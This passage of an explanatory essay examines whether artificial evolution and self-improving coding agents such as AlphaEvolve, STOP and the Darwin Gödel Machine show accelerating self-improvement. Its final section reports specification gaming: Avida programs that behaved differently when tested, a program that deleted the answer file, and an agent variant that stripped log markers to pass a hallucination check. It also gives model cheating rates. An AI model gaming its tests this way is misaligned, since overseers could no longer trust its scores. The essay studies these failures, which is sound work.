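For ten numbers, this means about 100 comparisons to reach a precision of one-thousandth and about 200 to reach one-millionth. Each halving of the error takes at least ten comparisons, however many halvings came before. For a design with a thousand numbers, each halving takes at least a thousand comparisons.

The proof does not restrict how the program uses the results. The program may keep a complete record, tune its mutation size, or rewrite its search rule after every comparison. The bound still holds as long as the program learns one bit at a time about a problem whose answer could be anywhere. If X is precision (1/ε), it can grow at most exponentially with the number of comparisons, which corresponds to a φ of 1.

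Testing more candidates at once brings diminishing returns. If a program tests 1,000 variants side by side and learns only which is best, it gains about as much information as from ten comparisons. Testing a million variants gives it about as much as twenty comparisons, so a thousand times as many computers only double the progress per round.

A program can get around the bound by ranking each new candidate against all the earlier ones, so that a single test can reveal more as the archive grows. Teytaud and Gelly constructed a problem on which progress per test speeds up in this way, but they call the proof "very artificial", and the number of comparisons still obeys the bound. A program can also use feedback that isn't limited to one bit, such as a gradient, which shows which direction leads uphill, or an error message, which may identify the faulty line of code.

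Another way around the bound is to make each comparison faster. The bound is measured in comparisons, not hours, so growth could still run away if a program designed computer chips and then ran on them. Designing a wing would not speed up the program's comparisons, however well it tunes its mutations.

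## Whether artificial evolution keeps finding new things

Even a fast search stops producing new things once there is nothing left to find. Life on Earth has produced new and more complex forms for billions of years, and researchers who try to reproduce this in computers call it open-ended evolution. Kurzweil told Stent in 2000 that evolution inside a computer would level off. The experiments began in 1953, and the results from the first half-century mostly support Kurzweil's claim.

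### Barricelli, Tierra and Avida

The Norwegian-Italian mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran some of the first experiments in artificial evolution on von Neumann's computer in Princeton. Von Neumann was also interested in self-reproducing machines. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that his theory separated the building machinery from a symbolic description that the machinery can copy and vary.

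Barricelli's world was simpler, a row of 512 cells that could each hold a whole number. At every step, each number copied itself as many cells away as its value, so a 3 made a copy three cells to the right and a −3 three cells to the left. When two numbers landed in the same cell, a collision rule could produce a mutation. Barricelli saw groups of numbers that could reproduce only together, and parasites that lived off them. But a single pattern tended to take over the row, and then little changed. He had more success when he gave different regions different rules and occasionally mixed their numbers.

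In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put one program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer called Tierra. The program could only copy itself, with occasional errors. Ray set no goal, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became immune, and others evolved to capture the parasites' processor time. One lineage evolved to copy three instructions in each pass of its copying loop, a technique that human programmers also use. After that, few new behaviours appeared, and later changes were mostly small gains in efficiency, probably because copying was the only thing to do in Tierra and the programs had become good at it. Ray later spread Tierra over a network of computers to give it a richer environment, but the burst of complexity he hoped for didn't come.

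Avida, a later system, gives its programs extra processor time for performing logic functions. In 2003 Lenski, whose bacteria the last section described, published an experiment in Avida with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami. They tested whether evolution could produce EQU, a function that compares two strings of binary digits and marks where they match. Avida's programs have only one basic logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

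No particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU, and some mutations on the way to it were harmful when they first occurred. The experiment is good evidence that selection can build a complex feature out of parts that were useful for something else. But the researchers had chosen which functions to reward, and EQU was the last on their list.

### What a plateau means

The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a way to measure whether a system is still producing adaptations. Each component, which might be a genotype in a simulation or a family of animals in the fossil record, gets a counter that rises for as long as the component exists. If aᵢ is the counter of component i and D is the number of components present, then

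mean activity = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_D) / D

Useless components can also last a while by luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a "shadow" copy of the system with the same births and deaths but randomly chosen survivors. New activity counts only components whose counters have just passed a threshold that counters in the shadow run rarely reach.

In 1998 Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder compared the fossil record with Echo, a simulated ecosystem designed by the computer scientist John Holland. Activity kept growing in the fossil record but stayed bounded in Echo. At such a plateau, mutation can continue and new types may keep replacing old ones indefinitely, but the stock of lasting adaptations no longer grows. Part of the fossil trend may arise because recent rocks preserve more species, but that is not a plausible explanation for the difference between Echo and the living world.

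Alastair Channon reported in 2001 that Geb, a world of simulated creatures with evolving neural networks, did pass the test. But the counters measure how long components last, not what they can do. A system can therefore be open-ended by Bedau's measure without becoming very capable, and an intelligence explosion requires capability.

### Koza's inventions

John Koza of Stanford University wanted useful results and set exact goals for his programs. In genetic programming, which he developed from the late 1980s, each candidate is a program in the form of a tree, and the computer makes offspring by swapping branches between two good parents. When the goal is an electronic circuit, the tree holds instructions for growing one from a simple starting circuit, and a simulator tests the result.

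By 2003 Koza's team had counted 36 results that were competitive with human work. Fifteen duplicated or infringed twentieth-century patents, six did the same for patents granted after 2000, and two were new inventions that the team considered patentable. Selection produced these inventions without a language model or a library of earlier designs.

The computer time required is less encouraging. Koza's team described a series of qualitatively better results that came with five successive, roughly tenfold increases in computer time. If each improvement takes ten times as much computer time as the last, progress stays steady only while computing power grows exponentially. Koza's faster computers came from the chip industry, not from his evolved circuits.

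### Language models make the changes

Swapping branches blindly breaks most programs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has a language model write the new versions instead. One of its problems was to find a large cap set, a collection of points on a grid with three positions in every dimension, where no three points lie on a line. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities:

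1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with nothing under it.
3. The language model fills in the third version.
4. The evaluator runs the program, checks for lines and counts the points. If the program works, it goes into the database with its score.

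FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. It needed a great many tries. For one related problem, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026), it generated two million programs at a cost of $800 to $1,400.

AlphaEvolve followed FunSearch in 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed 10 to 20, and that it needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It also performs better with larger language models, whereas FunSearch did not.

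Its best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, or matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program for finding such methods and marked the parts that it could change. A cycle went like this:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from the database, along with several others as inspiration.
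2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The instructions can evolve too, in a database of their own.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement. One edit added random noise to help the program explore, and another penalised values far from a whole or half number.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program from many random starting points. It rounds the results so that any method found is exact, then records the fewest multiplications reached and how often the program reached them.
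5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

Fifteen mutations produced a program that found a method with 48 multiplications. The method works for complex numbers, and therefore for ordinary ones. Earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The new method can be used that way. For matrices with n rows, it takes work in proportion to about n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's, a small gain on a problem that had been open for 56 years.

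### What AlphaEvolve has found, and what it did for its successor

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. In eleven dimensions, for instance, it arranged 593 spheres so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a larger trial of 67 problems, in which AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't rise gradually as solutions improved. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to look for grids of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible without forming certain patterns.

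Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Another rule, for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks, sped up an important operation in training Gemini by 23 per cent and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a language model, so in this case it helped to train the model it uses.

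The feedback was weak. If every round of improvement cut training time by 1 per cent, it would take 69 rounds to halve it. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round takes months. At three months a round, 69 rounds would take about seventeen years. Google can work on many parts of the system at once, so the halving could come much sooner, but each part has a limited amount of waste to remove. Finishing training 1 per cent sooner also does not improve the edits that Gemini proposes.

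### How much of this is selection

AlphaEvolve's success could come from selection, from what the language model already knows, or from both. Researchers can separate the two by removing one and running the search again, a test known as an ablation. The cleanest example is from chip design. *CoEvoP&R* (2026) describes a system that evolves rules for placing components on a chip, and compares three simpler searches with 24 evaluations each:

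| Search | Reduction in wire length | Reduction in congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes with selection, no language model | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Language model without repeated rounds | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Language model with selection on scores | 14.2% | 26.4% |

On this task the model alone did better than evolution alone, and combining them produced about the sum of their separate gains, or somewhat more. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), performance collapsed when the model saw randomly chosen earlier programs instead of the best ones. Hiding the numerical scores made little difference, so good examples seem to help the model even without their scores.

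*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is less favourable. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gives the model a random handful of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

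This is hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, where random examples ruined the search. The studies used different language models, which may explain part of the difference, and a stronger model may need less help from its examples. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and their simple methods failed badly on the sphere problem. They reached 438 against AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert advice.

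Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each. On the mathematical problems, the typical winning program was only six steps from the starting program, so most rounds went into branches that did not produce it. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run.

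Much of the later progress was fine-tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using an ordinary optimisation method and 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the final result of the evolutionary run. So after a few larger changes had supplied the important ideas, selection was doing what a standard tool could do with less computation.

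Long runs may not be the best use of a budget either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems from 40 separate starts for 200 rounds each. On a task of scheduling work for language models, one system, EvoX, got its best expected score with only 60 rounds per start, and further rounds added nothing. The best balance between starts and rounds varied between systems and tasks. The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of starts, so a single impressive run is weak evidence that a particular kind of selection works.

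Some improvement doesn't need selection on performance. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) raised a coding agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent by having a language model read several modified versions of the agent and combine their best features, without first testing those versions on coding tasks.

### Who widens the search

The plateaus in these runs resemble those in Tierra and Avida. A run exhausts the possibilities of its problem, and something from outside has to enlarge the problem. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of an inequality for which mathematicians want the smallest possible constant. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method they tried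 reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of current systems "confined" because people still choose the space the systems search.

The amount of human work this takes varies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

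A system can do some of the widening itself. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes one that reads the scientific literature between rounds. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution from the model's own knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation, then brought no further improvement. With the literature, the score reached 0.815 after five generations. The literature covers much more than any one problem, but other people wrote it, so the result shows that a search can absorb new ideas, not that it can keep generating them. A system that ran its own experiments and chose its own problems would be closer to open-ended evolution.

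### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Proofs are awkward targets for selection because a proof checker only accepts or rejects them and does not measure partial progress. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) addressed this in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They had language models compare unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converted the results into chess-style ratings, which an evolutionary algorithm used to decide which drafts to develop. Their full system solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

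Tsoukalas and colleagues then removed the evolutionary algorithm, along with a specialised proving tool. In this basic version, separate agents each revise their own draft in response to the checker's error messages, without sharing anything. The basic version also solved all nine Erdős problems, though at greater cost on the harder ones, so competition between drafts wasn't necessary for these nine. The researchers tested it only on problems that the full system had already solved, so the comparison can't show whether either version would solve problems that the other can't. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift towards simple loops as language models improve.

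That comparison, from May 2026, is some of the best evidence about the larger results that followed in the autumn, such as the one on Navier–Stokes. It suggests that those results did not need an evolving population of proofs, although one may have saved computing time. A company that runs thousands of attempts and keeps the one that passes the checker is selecting. But unless the attempts build on one another, there is no inheritance and so, by Lewontin's principles, no evolution. Passing partial proofs between agents comes closer to evolution.

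Selection may have contributed more during training, before anyone posed the problem. Companies train models to reason partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Like evolution, this uses trial and error, but it adjusts the weights of a single model instead of selecting from a population of models.

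## Whether programs that evolve their own code improve faster as they go

AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs while its own code stays the same. A program that rewrites itself tests the argument for a singularity more directly, because each improvement could help it find the next. If the argument is right, the gains should come faster over time.

To show that a program evolving its own code improves faster as it goes, researchers have to measure how much it improves with a given amount of effort and show that this improvement keeps growing. A rising score isn't enough, because a program that gains one point a week will improve a great deal in a year without speeding up.

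### Rules that changed rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built one of the first such programs. In the 1970s he wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, which started with elementary ideas about sets and some 250 rules of thumb for inventing and judging new ideas. AM reached prime numbers, but then its discoveries dwindled. Lenat thought its rules suited sets better than numbers, and AM had no way to invent new rules. So he wrote the rules of its successor, EURISKO, as pieces of code that other rules could examine, alter and test.

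EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit, because he had regularly gone through the results, removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. In their survey, Ren and colleagues consider this reliance on the user's judgement the program's main weakness. EURISKO eventually stalled too, and in 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into computers by hand.

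In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the learning procedure itself. Normally a person writes the rule by which an evolutionary algorithm changes its candidate solutions. In Schmidhuber's scheme that rule is also a program, so a second level of evolution can improve it, a third level can improve the second, and so on. Ren and colleagues explain that early self-modifying systems faced a very large search, because they had to find useful changes among vast numbers of low-level instructions or network weights, whereas a language model can propose a sensible change in ordinary code.

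In the 1990s Schmidhuber and others added a way to undo bad changes. Their program kept a list of its self-modifications and reversed any that were not followed by a rise in its rate of reward. But a rising rate of reward corresponds to a rising score, so it still doesn't show that the program is getting better at improving itself.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program divides its time between its task and searching for a proof that a particular change would increase its expected future reward, and it makes the change only if it finds one. The proof must show that changing now is better than continuing to search for something else, so every change the program makes is the best available, as far as it can prove from its assumptions about the world.

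This guarantee doesn't cover speed. The machine never makes a change it can't prove useful, even if the change would help a lot. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why such proofs are out of reach in practice. A new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Researchers can't prove in advance which will happen, but they can add the tool and count how many tasks the agent solves.

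### Tests in place of proofs

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for several better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. In the main problem, every string of ten binary digits has a label that depends on whether certain secret positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings.

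Average results rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but wrote faulty code for them, and the damaged improver then made the next change. If the model is too weak, each round can therefore leave the improver worse at the next.

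STOP keeps one improver at a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single one: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each step goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
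3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tries the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

A run of 80 steps took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose between them.

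On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent on the full set. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain, so a new set of tasks gives a better estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so that better agents didn't become better improvers. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system found its best SWE-bench agent after step 56. This is good evidence that letting improved agents make the changes kept progress going, but progress can continue at a steady or even falling pace. The archive also mattered, because it let the system return to agents that looked unpromising when they first appeared. The line leading to the best agent twice went through a child that scored worse than its parent. When the archive was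 removed, the system always built on the latest agent, so one bad change made all the later ones harder.

### Choosing parents and combining lineages

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which solves more coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues published in 2025, evaluates agents by their descendants instead. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it chooses a parent. The system adds up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on that record, and picks the agent with the highest number. Agents whose records show more success are usually picked, but those with short records still have a chance.

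Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants have solved 12 of 40. Agent B has solved 5 of 10, and its descendants 28 of 40. A has the higher score of the two agents, but when descendants are included, B's total is 66 per cent and A's is 36 per cent, so the system will nearly always build on B.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that supports this approach by showing that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true productivity of every family could do what a Gödel machine does. A real system has only a rough estimate from the tests it has run. It also ranks families by how many tasks the descendants solve rather than how much they improve on their ancestor, so a family can rank highly because it started well. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent on a 60-task sample of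 SWE-bench.

Two later systems let separate lineages learn from each other, much as sex lets organisms combine helpful mutations. In Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), *Group-Evolving Agents*, two parents share their code changes and test logs at each step, and each then produces a child using both sets. The researchers compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents:

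| | Starting score | Separate lineages | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The best agent in the shared version drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best agent in the version with separate lineages. In that version, some useful tools appeared in one branch and never reached the agent that needed them.

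The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley system's way of choosing parents but gives the parent more to learn from. Instead of always studying a single failure, the parent may compare its own attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. Liu and colleagues ran both systems with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and allowed each 200 evaluations and 24 new agents:

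| | Starting score | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel-Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60-task sample | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot sample | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The SWE-bench run took four days on eight high-end Nvidia processors. The two systems' results on SWE-bench differed by only three tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference on Polyglot is much larger, and the score fell to 74.6 per cent when Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages. They could do only a few repeated runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the results from both this system and Weng's suggest that combining lineages helps.

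### What the curves can and can't show

Weng and colleagues report that their system improved faster in the middle and later stages of its run. They suggest that by then it had collected enough different ideas to combine. But they also switched the language model that wrote the code from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, after 20 of the 30 steps on SWE-bench and 10 of the 20 on Polyglot. The comparison system got the same upgrade at the corresponding point, so the final difference between the two may well come from sharing. The speed-up can't count as self-acceleration, though, because the researchers supplied the better model.

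Even with the same model throughout, a score can bend upwards without the program getting any better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of an agent makes this easy to see. An agent has L features, of which d are faulty, and each task needs k features to work. The agent solves a task with probability

((L − d)/L)^k

Suppose there are 100 features, each task needs five, and the system repairs ten faults a week.

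| Week | Faults left | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3% |
| 1 | 40 | 8% |
| 2 | 30 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 59% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

The score rises by 5 points in the first week and 41 in the last, although the rate of repair stays constant. On a real benchmark, the score may instead rise more slowly towards the end because the last few tasks are much harder than the rest. The score could then level off even while the program was improving faster than ever.

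Liu and colleagues' model also leaves out the feedback needed for runaway improvement, because an agent's chance of repairing a fault it has found doesn't depend on how good the agent is. The Mendel system does better in the model only because its comparisons help it find faults. The simulated progress curves therefore can't show whether better agents are better at making improvements. The experiments don't settle the question either, because the results for the Huxley and Mendel systems give only their scores at the beginning and end.

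### Testing the improver itself

It is better to test the evolved code in a new setting. Researchers have done this in two ways, only one of which measures the ability to improve.

The first way is to move the finished agent to a different model or set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same model. Liu and colleagues' agent, evolved on Polyglot, raised the score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent. These results show that the new features are useful beyond the tasks and models that produced them, but they don't measure how good either agent would be at making further improvements.

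The second way is to move the improver and see how much it can improve something else. Zelikman and colleagues took one of their better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five new problems. Both it and the original improver started from the same solutions:

| Problem | Points gained with the original improver | Points gained with the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 0.4 | 12.8 |
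| Assigning facilities to locations | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network in two (Maxcut) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Finding the secret positions without noise | 9.3 | 31.7 |

The evolved improver gained more on all five problems, so STOP had become better at improving programs in general, not only solutions to the problem it practised on. However, these are small computing problems that a program can score quickly, and improving an improver is itself a programming task.

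An agent that gets better at a task other than programming, such as writing poetry, does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each program into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent is instructed only to modify any part of the code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, work that Jenny Zhang also led, people had written a fixed procedure for deciding what to change.

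On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, reaching 26.7 per cent from a lower start of 8.4 per cent. In runs of 100 steps, it showed an advantage on two other tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers it had not seen, its median result over five runs was 71 per cent correct, compared with zero when the original meta agent made all the changes.

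Zhang and colleagues then took meta agents from these runs and moved them to a new subject, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze each meta agent so that it could no longer improve itself, and gave it 50 steps to produce better graders. Their measure is

imp@50 = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

They picked the agent that scored best on one set of solutions and measured its score on another. They also transferred each half of the program separately to find out which half mattered.

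| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence that a program has evolved a better improver outside programming. With the same starting grader and number of steps, the evolved meta agents produced gains of 0.55 to 0.66, while the original produced at most 0.13. The experiment comes close to the hardest test of recursive self-improvement from the first section, in which a revised improver must outperform its parent because of what it has learned.

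The size of the gain is misleading, though. The starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. With four possible grades, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.25. The evolved meta agents may have done well partly because they were better at noticing and fixing such faults, which is useful but much easier than designing a better AI.

Much of what the meta agents had learned was good record-keeping. One wrote code to track scores from step to step and kept notes on what to try next. A note about the paper reviewers recorded that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was more balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. A program can gain a lot by starting to keep notes, but it can do this only once, and after that it needs some other way to get better at making improvements.

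### Whether the improvement compounds

If evolved improvers keep getting better at improving, their lead should grow as they continue. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the system modify itself for 200 steps on the grading task. Runs that began with evolved agents had a head start, but their median score reached only 0.64, compared with 0.61 for runs that began with the original agent, a difference that could be chance.

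The frozen meta agents had already reached 0.63 in 50 steps. Allowing further self-improvement over four times as many steps added almost nothing, so progress on this task levelled off.

The task may not have left room for a larger lead. A hand-designed grader scored 0.67, and 200 steps of evolution raised the score only to 0.70. If 0.70 is close to the most the language model can achieve, an improver twice as good might do no better. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, which they regard as a long-term aim.

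A test of acceleration would compare at least three improvers from successive stages of one run, on a new subject with plenty of room for progress. Each would start with the same agent and have the same budget. Gains of 10, 20 and 40 points would mean that the ability to improve was compounding, provided that a point is equally hard to gain at every level. Gains of 10, 20 and 22 would mean that it had risen once and then levelled off. The transfer experiments with STOP and the hyperagents compare only an original improver with an evolved one, so they show that the rate of improvement can rise, which a runaway requires, but not that it keeps rising. STOP's results over successive rounds come closer to such a test, but three rounds on one kind of problem are too few to show a trend.

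### What these systems leave unchanged

All of these language-model systems change only their scaffold, not the weights of the model that proposes the changes. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, but less lasting. Zhang and colleagues write that agents like theirs could in principle rewrite the code that trains their own model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive. Until a system does this, it can make better use of its model's abilities but can't give the model new ones. STOP's failures with GPT-3.5 suggest that this is an important limit.

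Testing accounts for much of the cost. Weng and colleagues estimate that a run of their system costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, mostly for evaluating agents. A 100-step run of the hyperagents on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), including about 51 million for evaluation. Even if writing the changes used no tokens, the same total would cover only about 1.7 times as many steps.

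The outer procedure is mostly fixed as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains its archive or chooses parents. In the main hyperagent experiments, the program also couldn't change the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents, though Zhang and colleagues have begun to let it alter how it chooses parents. Other researchers have tried evolving the evaluators along with the agents. Frontis-MA1 also uses evolution, and its developers say the evolutionary system stays largely fixed.

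These outer procedures improved between 2025 and 2026. Judging agents by their descendants, sharing experience within a group and comparing lineages were changes to the search itself, and the later systems got better results with them. But people devised and tested these changes, so they aren't examples of a program speeding itself up.

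## Who or what supplies the test that selection needs

People chose the tests for nearly all the programs that evolve their own code. The choice matters because selection improves whatever the fitness function rewards, and improves other qualities only if they are linked to a high score. If faster wolves catch more prey and so leave more cubs, the population will become faster over generations, but it will become cleverer only if clever wolves also leave more cubs.

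A test must also be able to tell the candidates apart. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow bell curves with variances V_q and V_e. When a candidate scores above average, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is, on average,

V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Early in a search, the candidates differ a lot. If their quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5, 80 per cent of a high scorer's lead over the average reflects real quality. Once the poor candidates have gone and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 2, that share is only 14 per cent, and selection mostly favours candidates that were lucky or exploited loopholes in the test. Repeating the test averages out the luck but doesn't close the loopholes. In runaway self-improvement, candidates would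 soon be better than the people who wrote the test, so the test would have to keep distinguishing better work from worse even when those people couldn't do the work themselves.

### Programs that met the score and missed the aim

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected cases in which evolution surprised the people running it. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some instead evolved tall bodies and fell over, which counted as moving fast. In another case, a system that repairs software by evolution had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which has no items to be out of order. Another program deleted the file of correct answers and received a perfect score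 for producing no output.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Programs soon evolved that didn't copy themselves when given the test's particular inputs. He then made the inputs match those of the main world, and programs evolved that used their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. Selection kept random changes that happened to get programs past the test, so the programs didn't have to understand it.

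Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in coding agents, which sometimes reported running a tool when they hadn't. The check for this fault relied on markers in the agents' logs. One variant removed the markers, so it got a perfect score even though the fault remained.

Some recent models rarely cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the startup Gray Swan found cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other companies' models had double-figure rates. But an evolutionary search makes many attempts and keeps those with the best scores. If a hundred independent attempts each offer an opportunity to cheat, a model with a rate of 0.8 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at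 least once, and a model with a rate of 4.1 per cent has a chance of over 98 per cent. If cheating earns full marks, the search is likely to use that attempt as a parent for later ones.

### Where a machine can check the answer

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It can be much simpler than whatever found the proof, so it works just as well on proofs that no person could have discovered. Such a test stays informative however good the candidates become, which is probably one reason AI advanced so quickly in mathematics in 2026. But a checker doesn't test whether a theorem was worth proving, or whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

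Games have a similar advantage. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate, so winning never became easy.

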